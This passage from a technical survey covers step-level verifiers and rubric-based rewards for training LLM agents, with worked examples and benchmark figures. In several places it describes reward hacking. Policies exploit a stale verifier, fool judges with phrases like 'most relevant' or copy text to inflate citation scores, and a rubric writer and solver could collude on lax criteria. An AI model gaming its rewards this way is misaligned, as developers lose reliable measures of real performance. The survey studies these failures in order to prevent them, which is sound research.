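Here $G(s,a)$ is the set of trajectories that took action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the step when they took it, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ (usually zero until the end), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. B and D made the same first search and one of them succeeded, so the target for that search is 0.5 without discounting.

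If only one trajectory passed through a step, the target is that trajectory's result. This seems to have been common, since Choudhury found that far fewer states had repeat visits. The verifier then has to do most of the averaging itself, by learning to give similar scores to similar steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* that exact repeats are rare in open-ended language environments. That is a fair criticism of the lookup table, but a verifier can still learn from targets based on a single trajectory.

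The verifier trains on these targets with a cross-entropy loss:

$$-\left[\hat{Q}\log Q + (1-\hat{Q})\log(1-Q)\right]$$

For a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the prediction $Q$ is also 0.75. The policy is then trained to choose actions that the verifier scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its previous version. This is an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the verifier as the critic. Once the policy has improved, the cycle repeats with new trajectories.

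Choudhury ran three cycles in ALFWorld, the household simulation, using 3-billion-parameter Llama models for both the policy and the verifier.

| Policy | Success alone | Success when a verifier picks from 16 candidates each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After cycle 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After cycle 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After cycle 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 76.1% with the same prompt and no training. It was a strong model in 2024, but the result is little evidence of how the method compares with current models.

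Exploration also limited the first cycle. With the same verifier, the policy peaked at 82% when half of its training states came from an expert's trajectories, and at 84% when it was prompted to try out strategies. A disappointing result from step scores can therefore mean that the agent never tried the actions that would have scored well.

Training was also unstable with too few trajectories. In one experiment with 10,000, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the verifier. Training became stable when the targets also included the advantage under a reference policy, an existing agent with 65% success, and the new policy reached 82%. But estimating that advantage used 70,000 trajectories from the reference policy.

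### Learning from demonstrations

Choudhury's InversePRM needs no outcome rewards at all. It uses demonstrations by an expert and trains the verifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The classifier doesn't look at $Q(s,a)$ directly but at the difference

$$Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take there. Since $Q$ estimates all the reward still to come, subtracting the later part leaves the reward for the step itself. Training pushes this difference up on the expert's steps and down on steps from every earlier version of the agent.

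With 10,000 demonstrations, success in ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one cycle and 86.6% after two. The expert reached 91.0%, and a model that only imitated the same demonstrations reached 63.4%. Choudhury attributes the imitator's lower score to its difficulty recovering once it strays from what the expert did.

InversePRM also beat AgentPRM after one cycle, 82.8% to 73.9%. It's unclear how much sampling it saved, because the paper reports 10,000 trajectories per cycle for AgentPRM in one place and 70,000 in another. The labels also rest on the crude assumption that everything the expert does is good and everything the agent does is worse. As the agent improves, more of its good steps are labeled negative.

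### Promise and progress in Xi's AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues also work from complete trajectories. Their targets come from temporal-difference learning, which builds the target for one step partly out of the verifier's own predictions for later steps. Let $M_t$ be the verifier's current prediction of success after step $t$. The temporal-difference residual is how much the prediction moved, plus any reward that arrived:

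$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

Generalized advantage estimation adds up the residuals from this step to the end of the run, giving less weight to later ones. The target $\hat{Q}_t$ is that sum plus the previous prediction:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \hat{Q}_t = \hat{A}_t + M_{t-1}$$

The last step's target is the actual outcome. Xi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

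Suppose there is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$, and the verifier predicts 0.5 at the start of the Tokarev task, 0.7 after the first search and 0.9 after the second. Trajectory D then fails. Counting the outcome as the final value, the residuals are +0.2, +0.2 and −0.9, and the target for the first search is

$$0.5 + 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.95^2 \times (-0.9) \approx 0.08$$

In trajectory B, which succeeds, the last residual is +0.1 and the target for the same search is 0.98. If both trajectories are equally common, a verifier trained on squared error learns to predict about 0.53, the average of the two targets. On a run this short, the method is nearly the same as labelling every step with the final result and letting the verifier average those labels. On a 20-step run, which is the limit in two of the three test environments, the outcome makes up only 38% of the first step's target,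 and the verifier's own predictions make up the rest. These predictions vary less than a single outcome, but they can be badly wrong early in training.

Xi and colleagues call the predicted chance of success a step's promise, and the change from the previous step its progress. The verifier's loss has a term for each:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

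The paper sets $\beta$ to 1, and removing the progress term lowered performance. The derivation assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. This holds in a shop simulation but not with a live customer. When results are random, a change in the prediction may reflect luck rather than the quality of the step.

The tests used WebShop, a grid world called BabyAI and a crafting game called TextCraft. The verifier guided a beam search, which tries several actions at each step, scores them and keeps the most promising partial runs. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent and the widest search, the results were:

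| Verifier guiding the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |
| Step values from the trajectory's outcome | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Outcome only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |

The headline claim of more than eight times the compute efficiency of these other reward models refers to the number of attempts sampled at run time. The saving in labelling is smaller. Monte Carlo labels used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times as many on BabyAI and 1.5 times as many on mathematics problems. The verifiers trained on them also did slightly worse, for example scoring 70.5 against 76.0 on WebShop with the widest search. However, these labels were all-or-nothing, counting one success in 16 the same as 16 in 16. Fractional labels from the same continuations might have narrowed the gap without using more tokens.

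### Step rewards without step labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues derive step rewards from a second language model that they train alongside the policy. It learns from pairs of trajectories on the same task, one better and one worse, and training makes the better one more probable relative to a recent snapshot of the policy. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \text{history})}$$

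where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the snapshot and $\beta$ is 0.05. A step that $\pi_\phi$ makes twice as probable gets about +0.035, and one that it makes half as probable gets −0.035. The loss for a pair compares the totals, with $\sigma$ as the logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_t r_t^{+} - \sum_t r_t^{-}\right)$$

This is a multi-turn version of direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

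The loss compares whole trajectories, but it still assigns some credit to single steps. If B is the better trajectory and D the worse, both make the same two searches, so the rewards for those searches cancel in the subtraction. Only the rewards for the final answers remain, and the model learns to prefer 1755 to 1940. This is better credit assignment than GRPO achieves on the same pair. If the better trajectory is A, however, training favours A's guess over D's first search. Nothing in the data marks the guess as unearned, so the method fails here in the same way as outcome rewards.

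It also assumes a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of one trajectory being judged better than another depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' totals. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, included a stronger theorem that the step rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The proof required a perfectly optimised verifier and concerned the total over a trajectory, not each step's share. The 2026 version omits the theorem from its main text.

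To update the policy, Liu, Wang and colleagues standardise the step rewards across all the steps in a group and add the result to the usual outcome advantage. A group in which every attempt succeeded can't supply a pair to train the verifier, but it can still train the policy because its steps have different rewards.

They added the step rewards to RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each reward with the mean of the others in its group. Averaged over three training seeds, the success rate rose from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A competing method that groups identical states reached 84.1% ± 3.9 points on WebShop, so the lead over it is uncertain. All these figures are each method's best score on validation tasks, which overstates every method's performance.

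In single-run comparisons on WebShop, rewards for whole steps gave 89.1% and rewards for individual tokens gave 82.0%. VisualSokoban's own step penalties raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while the learned rewards gave 93.0%, so an exact signal from the environment is not necessarily informative.

The paper also claims gains of "14%" and "48%" in SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations. The scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, or by about 2% and 7%.

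### Rewarding only the verdict on the outcome

Fan, Cong and colleagues reported modest gains on AgentProcessBench using Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), which also needs only outcomes to train a verifier. The verifier reads a finished trajectory, reasons about it in words, labels each step and predicts whether the whole attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the step labels are not rewarded directly. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation then uses this reward to reinforce the whole output, including the reasoning and the labels.

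Suppose the verifier reads D four times. On two readings it notices that 1940 is the year of a name change, marks the last step wrong and predicts failure. On the other two it accepts the date and predicts success. The readings that predict failure get an advantage of +0.5 and the others get −0.5, so training reinforces marking the last step wrong. With A, training instead reinforces accepting the unsupported guess, because readings that mark it wrong, and therefore predict failure, get a lower advantage than readings that accept it.

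Fan, Cong and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model's initial reading $R$ provides. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before any reasoning. $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate $P_e$. $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

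Suppose success and failure are equally likely, so the outcome carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and the verifier predicts it wrongly 10% of the time. Its reasoning then leaves at most 0.47 bits of that uncertainty. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about them. If the labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, that minimum drops to 0.03 bits. Agent runs are closer to the second case because they can fail without a clearly bad step. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the labels the verifier prints are correct, only that its reasoning contains information about the correct ones.

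Training with this method on 3,200 trajectories labelled only by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen thinking model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above every verifier in the earlier table. The related Instruct model gained 13.9 points, but only 0.7 when it had to print labels without reasoning first. Two annotators checked the Instruct model's feedback on 60 solutions. It located the first error in 47 and explained the error accurately in 38 of those.

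Getting better at finding errors did not help much with choosing answers. When the thinking model picked the best of eight solutions, its average accuracy was 72.8% before training and 73.3% after.

During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, presumably because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. Fan, Cong and colleagues suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter. A developer can monitor both without ground-truth step labels.

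### Using a verifier at run time

During training, a verifier's scores change the policy's weights, and the developer can discard the verifier afterwards. At run time the weights stay fixed, and the verifier chooses among candidates for as long as the agent is in use. A wrong score at run time causes one bad choice, but during training it can help teach the policy to make the same mistake repeatedly.

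Choudhury's verifier picks from 16 candidate actions at each turn before the agent acts, so no environment has to be restored, but its scores can't take the action's result into account. The benefit depended heavily on the policy. The first verifier added 3 points to the policy it learned from and 10 points to the next one, which presumably proposed better candidates. Xi's beam search is more demanding because it continues several partial runs at once, and each needs its own copy of the environment.

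A developer can also choose among finished attempts without training a verifier. An ordinary judge prints only its most likely score, whereas *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and another attempt 90% and 10%. It would print 5 for both, but their averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second ranks higher. The method also uses a 20-point scale, repeats the judgement several times and averages over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output is right and whether its logs are free of errors.

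Two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of them correct, illustrate the difference. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. The averaged score on the 20-point scale was higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the incorrect one 23 times.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Kwok and colleagues' choice | At least one attempt correct |
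|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks), 5 attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 3 attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Choosing among attempts this way captures a quarter to two fifths of the possible gain. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks, so the improvement there is about three tasks. For SWE-Bench Verified, the three attempts came from three different models. The best of these scored 76.8% alone, so the gain over using that model was 1.4 points. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, which gathers evidence by running checks on the finished work, reports better accuracy than Kwok's method on 445 Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs.

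Kwok and colleagues also built an extension for coding agents that samples several responses to each request and passes on the best one, so selection happens at each step. The extension can also display the verifier's score during a run as a sign of progress. However, the score rose with the step number almost as consistently in failed runs (rank correlation 0.77) as in successful ones (0.85), so a rising score mostly shows that the agent is further along in its run.

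The same scores helped less as a training reward, at least in mathematics. Adding them to GRPO let an 8-billion-parameter model reach a given accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps.

### When the policy changes

A verifier learns from the trajectories of a particular policy, which then changes as the agent is trained. Labels that measure a step's chance of leading to success therefore go out of date, even for familiar steps. A search that led to the right answer 75% of the time may do so 95% of the time once the agent reads passages more carefully. Labels of correctness don't go out of date in this way, because misreading a date is an error under any policy. But any verifier's scores may be arbitrary on steps unlike those it learned from.

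In Choudhury's experiment, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps against a fixed verifier, while the verifier's average score kept rising. The policy had found actions that scored well but didn't work. Choudhury also trained several verifiers on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the policy reached situations the data didn't cover, but all the scores rose together. So neither a rising score nor agreement among verifiers shows that the policy is still improving.

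Retraining the verifier on new trajectories allowed further progress over repeated cycles in ALFWorld. Choudhury also penalises the policy for moving far from the version that produced the verifier's data. Liu, Wang and colleagues update the verifier at every training step on the policy's latest trajectories, and drop the penalty so that the agent can explore freely. This keeps the verifier current but requires training a second model throughout.

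The dependable way to detect an outdated verifier is to compare its scores with real results on fresh runs. If the runs it scores around 0.8 succeed only 60% of the time, it is out of date. Choudhury considers regular tests of success hard to scale. In Choudhury's method they require extra runs, because the policy trains on single actions from stored states and never finishes a task during the update. With GRPO, every trajectory already ends in an outcome, so the comparison adds almost no work.

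The sample needs to be large enough. With two independent tests of 135 tasks each, roughly the size of Choudhury's test set, a fall from 82% to 70% is a little over twice its standard error, but a fall of five points could easily be chance.

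## Writing a rubric for each query

Instead of training a step-level verifier, a developer can have a language model write a rubric of grading criteria for each query and have a judge apply it. Most research on these rubrics concerns single long answers in fields like medicine, where no program can check the result, so using them to grade an agent's steps takes some adaptation.

### Rubrics as Rewards

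Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Before training, a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each question with a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, labeling each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A Pitfall criterion describes a likely mistake, and an answer meets the criterion by avoiding that mistake.

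One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and an important one is that it explains why doctors start with a partial correction.

During training, the policy writes 16 answers to each question. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is a weighted average:

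$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. GRPO then turns the 16 rewards into advantages as usual. An ordinary outcome reward is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the reference.

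In their most informative experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and tested on 1,000 others. Physicians wrote the benchmark's own grading criteria.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw only the question | 32.0% |
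| Rubric by a model that also saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed grading against a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points. The rubric had a clear advantage only when its writer also had the reference answer. HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may also favour policies trained on them. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check. On that test, the rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 7% over the judge's plain grade.

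### One verdict per criterion or one overall grade

The rubric scores in the table come from a variant in which the judge reads the whole list of criteria and their labels, then gives a single grade from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. This did better overall than adding up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle.

The weights may not matter much. In a further test, removing the labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so covering more aspects of the answer seemed to help. However, apparently almost identical set-ups scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

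An overall grade also takes less compute. If every criterion gets its own judge call, grading 16 answers on 7.5 criteria takes 120 calls per question, against 16 for overall grades. A judge can return all its verdicts on an answer in one call, but *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades each criterion independently so that one verdict doesn't influence another.

Separate verdicts also show which part of an agent's work failed. A failed criterion about the search locates the fault there, whereas a grade of 6 out of 10 could reflect a bad search or a bad answer.

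### A rubric for the Tokarev question

The judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* reads only the finished answer. A judge grading an agent's work must also read the agent's searches. The table applies an invented rubric to the four Tokarev trajectories, using the weights above and assuming the wrong guess in trajectory C was not 1940.

| Criterion | Weight | A (guessed right) | B (looked it up) | C (guessed wrong) | D (misread the date) |
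|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits 1755 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not submit the year of a renaming | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieves a passage naming Tokarev's university | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retrieves a passage with its founding year before submitting | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward from the first two criteria** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| **Reward from all four** | | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
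| **Advantage from all four** | | −0.13 | +1.60 | −1.14 | −0.33 |

The first two criteria concern only the answer, and no criterion of this kind can distinguish A from B, because both submitted the same answer. The two criteria about the search do distinguish them, and the advantage of the lucky guess falls from +1 under the outcome reward to −0.13. This is why the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) recommends rubrics as a complement to answer checking even where a correct answer exists.

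The good searches in D still receive the negative advantage of the whole trajectory. D also scores slightly below A, so a developer who prefers honest research to a lucky guess would have to give the search criteria more weight.

The wording of a criterion also matters. "Makes two searches" would also separate A from B, but it would penalise an agent that found both facts in one passage and train it to add a pointless search.

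### What the writer needs to see

A model that writes a rubric from the question alone can use only what it learned in training. Its rubric can require the agent to identify Tokarev's university, but the model may be unable to supply the founding year, let alone the university's change of name in 1940. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and none of the resulting policies was as good as the one trained with reference-based rubrics.

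A reference answer supplies 1755 but doesn't show which mistakes the policy makes. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the writer two responses, one from a stronger teacher model and one from the policy before training. The writer creates criteria from what appears only in the teacher's response. For the Tokarev question, comparing B with A could produce the criteria about retrieving passages, and comparing B with D could produce the one about the renaming. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of response quality, the trained model scored 76.5 when the writer was given both responses and 71.1 when it was given only the teacher's.

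They also found that a vague question limits how good its rubric can be. One user asked what testosterone levels are safe for men. A simple rewrite asked for the limit in a named 2018 guideline, but every sampled response failed all six resulting criteria, so none of the criteria separated the responses. A better rewrite described an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the responses. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered the Arena-Hard score from 71.0 to 68.6, so training with poor rubrics can be worse than no further training.

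Zhang and colleagues fix their rubrics before training. A fixed rubric can miss habits that the policy develops later, such as calling its own answer "most relevant", which fools the judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from human-written rubrics and adds criteria at every update. The method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover, turns them into criteria and removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.

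Their argument for adding criteria is a bound on the error in the policy's update:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\; \|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update direction under a complete rubric, $g_R$ is the direction under the current one, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's output is to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound, but the derivation assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad one.

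On AlpacaEval, which compares responses in pairs, the new criteria raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, while criteria from single responses raised it only to 48.1%. After a correction for response length, the gain from the paired method shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 (28.0% to 30.4%), so longer answers may account for much of the original gain.

### How DR Tulu adds and drops criteria

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Before training, a program searches for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes starting criteria from the documents it finds. These criteria stay in force throughout. Each time the question comes up in training, the rubric changes as follows:

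1. The policy produces several responses, and GPT-4.1 reads them along with the searches behind them and the existing criteria.
2. GPT-4.1 proposes positive criteria for useful things that a response found, and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score.
3. A judge gives each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
4. The program drops any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the highest, up to a fixed number.

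Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one criterion (standard deviation 0.5) and 1, 0, 0 and 0 on another (standard deviation 0.43). If there is room for only one, the first stays. Selecting criteria by standard deviation removes those the policy has mastered, but it also removes those that no response meets yet, and it favours an even split over a rare success that might be more worth reinforcing.

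Each question has its own store of criteria, so GPT-4.1 has to propose the criterion against copying again for each one, even though it would suit almost any question.

To compare starting rubrics, Shao and colleagues trained a model for 500 steps with each type, keeping the criteria fixed, and averaged its scores over four benchmarks. The average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on a search, 55.6 with criteria written from memory and 54.8 with one general grading prompt for all questions. The general prompt raised the score on one benchmark by 7 points but lowered scores on the other three. In a longer run, letting the criteria change during training improved scores by up to 2 points.

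The method doesn't need a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, both wrote and applied the rubrics, training still gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. The rubric writer sees the agent's searches, but the judge scores only the final answer, so DR Tulu improves the outcome reward for open-ended research without grading the steps directly.

### Signs of a bad rubric

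A criterion that every response passes is useless in GRPO. Suppose the Tokarev rubric also required the agent to submit a year. If the old criteria have total weight $W$ and the new one has weight $w$, every reward changes from $r$ to

$$\frac{W r + w}{W + w}$$

GRPO compares responses within a group, which cancels this exactly, so the advantages stay the same and the developer has paid for extra judging. A criterion that every response fails has no effect either. Zhang and colleagues keep only questions whose rubrics the starting policy passes 20% to 50% of the time, and removing this filter lowered the score on the hard Arena-Hard prompts by 6.8 points.

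Overlapping criteria count one fault twice. The bicarbonate rubric has an essential criterion for applying the dosage formula and an important one for showing the calculation. An answer that gives the right dose without any working fails both and loses 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 32%. Without the important criterion, it would lose 1.0 of 4.6 points, or 22%.

The same rubric has a pitfall that reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". The paper gives pitfalls positive weights because they are supposed to describe avoiding a mistake. This one describes making the mistake, so a judge that applied it literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

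Some criteria require knowledge that the judge lacks. For example, "gives the correct founding year" leaves out the year, which "submits 1755" includes. Zhang and colleagues measured how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 on both types of criteria. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.72 when the criterion contained the knowledge needed and 0.61 when it didn't, though the second figure is based on only 59 judgements.

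Judges also give credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a criterion required the model to ask for a patient's location, and the judge passed a response that only noted that guidelines vary by region.

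### Improving the rubric and training its writer

MetaRubric addresses this partly through scoring. The judge scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three scores counts. MetaRubric also revises the rubrics between training stages, without training the model that writes them. It puts more weight on the types of criteria that the policy fails most often, and it clarifies loose wording, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

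Revisions can drift toward whatever the policy already does. To prevent this, Fan and Yoon accept a new wording only if it improves the judge's agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score on the hard part of HealthBench from 13.0% to 9.8%. Each result comes from a single training run.

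*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the rubric. The agent splits a task into subtasks and gives each to a copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the parent agent writes weighted criteria for the subtask, and these stay fixed. When the copy finishes, the same model scores its work against them, and the score is the copy's reward.

Suppose the subtask is to find the founding year of Moscow State University. If the rubric writer and the solver were both rewarded for higher scores, the writer could require only that the solver submit a year. The solver would meet this requirement without searching, and both would get higher rewards while the answers got no better.

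Lyu and colleagues therefore train the writer on results from outside the model. They restore the environment to the moment of delegation and run the subtask several times. A program or an external judge marks each run as a success or a failure. For every pair of a success and a failure, with rubric scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

where $\delta$ is the margin by which the success should win. Take a margin of 0.2. A rubric that gives the success 0.9 and the failure 0.4 has no loss. The lax rubric gives both runs 1 and has a loss of 0.2, so raising all scores together gains the writer nothing. A rubric that gives the success 0.4 and the failure 0.9 has a loss of 0.7.

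In TextWorld-Sync, a set of simulated coordination tasks, training the writer this way raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 51.1% to 60.3%. In a crafting game, the rate rose from 72.3% to 74.8%. When Lyu and colleagues also rewarded the writer for spreading scores apart, the crafting game's success rate fell to 65.8%. A rubric can produce a wide spread by giving different scores to two attempts that failed equally, or by ranking failures above successes. This is a reason for caution about DR Tulu's selection rule, although DR Tulu uses spread only to choose among criteria, not to train the writer.

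Restoring the environment has the same drawbacks as Monte Carlo labelling, but the method needs it only when updating the writer, which happens in 2 of every 20 updates. On TextWorld-Sync, the full method made about 36,000 calls to an external judge during training, compared with 148,000 for an earlier method that used the judge to reward subtasks directly.

### What is lost when a rubric is thrown away

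When a model writes the rubric before training, discarding it afterwards wastes little compute. Writing takes about one call per question, because the same rubric is reused whenever the question comes up, while judging takes at least 16 calls each time. A shared rubric would save the writing calls but none of the judging calls. Discarding criteria wastes more compute when a method writes them during training, since Rezaei and colleagues compare eight pairs of responses for every question in each update.

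In return, a per-query rubric fits its query exactly. When Lyu and colleagues had the untrained policy write one rubric for all subtasks in the crafting game, the success rate was 67.8%, compared with 72.3% with a separate rubric for each. Gunjal and colleagues also got worse results from a fixed list of general criteria. But these general rubrics were crude, and nobody revised them during training. ARCO and ARBOR offer a more direct comparison for search agents, since both include per-query rubrics as baselines.

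Old criteria can also become less useful for the questions they came from. Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on MetaRubric's final rubrics from the start, and it scored 9.0% on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. The final rubrics had adapted to the mistakes a policy makes late in training, which may not be the ones a new policy most needs to fix.

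Some criteria should be reusable across queries. The two in the Tokarev rubric about retrieving a passage would work for almost any lookup question if the names were replaced with "the entity" and "the property". With per-query rubrics, the writer has to come up with them again for each query, and may sometimes fail to.

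## Turning rubric verdicts into credit for individual steps

With the weighted rubric for the Tokarev question, all of trajectory D, including its good searches, got an advantage of −0.33, even though the judge had passed D on both criteria about retrieving passages. The formula combined the four verdicts into one weighted average, which no longer showed which criteria D had passed.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often one reward for a whole mathematics solution gives individual steps the wrong credit. They sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a language model mark each step. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would share the reward. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would share the penalty. The marking model was prompted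 to treat all earlier steps as correct, so a step that follows correctly from an earlier error counts as correct. Under AgentProcessBench's error-propagation rule, the 49.9% figure would be lower.

A developer can avoid this loss by grading each step against criteria written for that step. Alternatively, a judge can apply one rubric to the whole trajectory and name the steps that led to each verdict, and a formula then assigns credit or blame to those steps.

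### ARCO: new criteria at every step

Tian and colleagues' method, ARCO, writes new criteria for each action. Its rubric model is a small open model with two outputs. The first is three written criteria, and the second is three scores between −1 and 1. The step score $s_t$ is the average of these scores. For B's second search, the three criteria might be whether the query names the right university, asks for the founding year and avoids repeating an earlier search.

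The rubric model takes the question, the steps so far and the action as input, but not what the search returns, so a sensible search that finds nothing useful can still score well.

The rubric model first learns by imitation. GPT-4o-mini attempts the training questions, and GPT-5.4 writes criteria and scores for each step. Tian and colleagues chose a weak agent on purpose, because a near-perfect one would supply few bad steps to learn from. After this warm-up there is no outside judge, and the rubric model learns only from whether runs succeed. For a trajectory with outcome $R$ (1 or 0), its loss is

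$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term pushes the step scores to sum to the outcome. For D, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5 do this, but so do three zeros, and the outcome alone doesn't determine which split is right. The KL term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the model for moving away from the wording it learned in the warm-up. Without it, the model could write meaningless text that happened to produce scores with the right sum. The penalty keeps the criteria readable, but nothing in the loss directly rewards better criteria.

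This training can reduce the credit a lucky guess gets. The rubric model isn't given the reference answer, so it can't distinguish a right guess from a wrong one unless it has already learned the fact. If one in five unsupported guesses succeeds, a score of 0.2 minimizes squared error, so A's guess gets about 0.2 instead of 1.

### What happens to D's good searches

ARCO doesn't train the policy on each step's own score. It adds up the scores from that step to the end, then subtracts the average of the same quantity for steps in the same position, such as all first searches in the batch:

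$$A_t = \alpha\,(G_t - \bar{G}_{b(t)}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} s_k$$

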